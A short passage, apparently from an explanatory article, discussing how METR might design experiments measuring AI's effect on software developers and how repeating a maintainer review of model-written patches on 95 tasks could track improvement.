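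How quickly real-world results become known also depends on the field. Forecasters learn within days whether a hurricane prediction was right, using storm tracks they would record anyway. In software, METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which should reduce the number of tasks developers withhold. It could also assign everyone fixed tasks, but these would be less realistic than developers' own work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would stop them from withholding particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join.

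Repeating an old study is another way to measure the rate of improvement. The same maintainers could review new models' patches for the same 95 tasks. Their standards may change as agents write more of the code they see, as METR notes, so the new batch should include some of the old patches to reveal any change.
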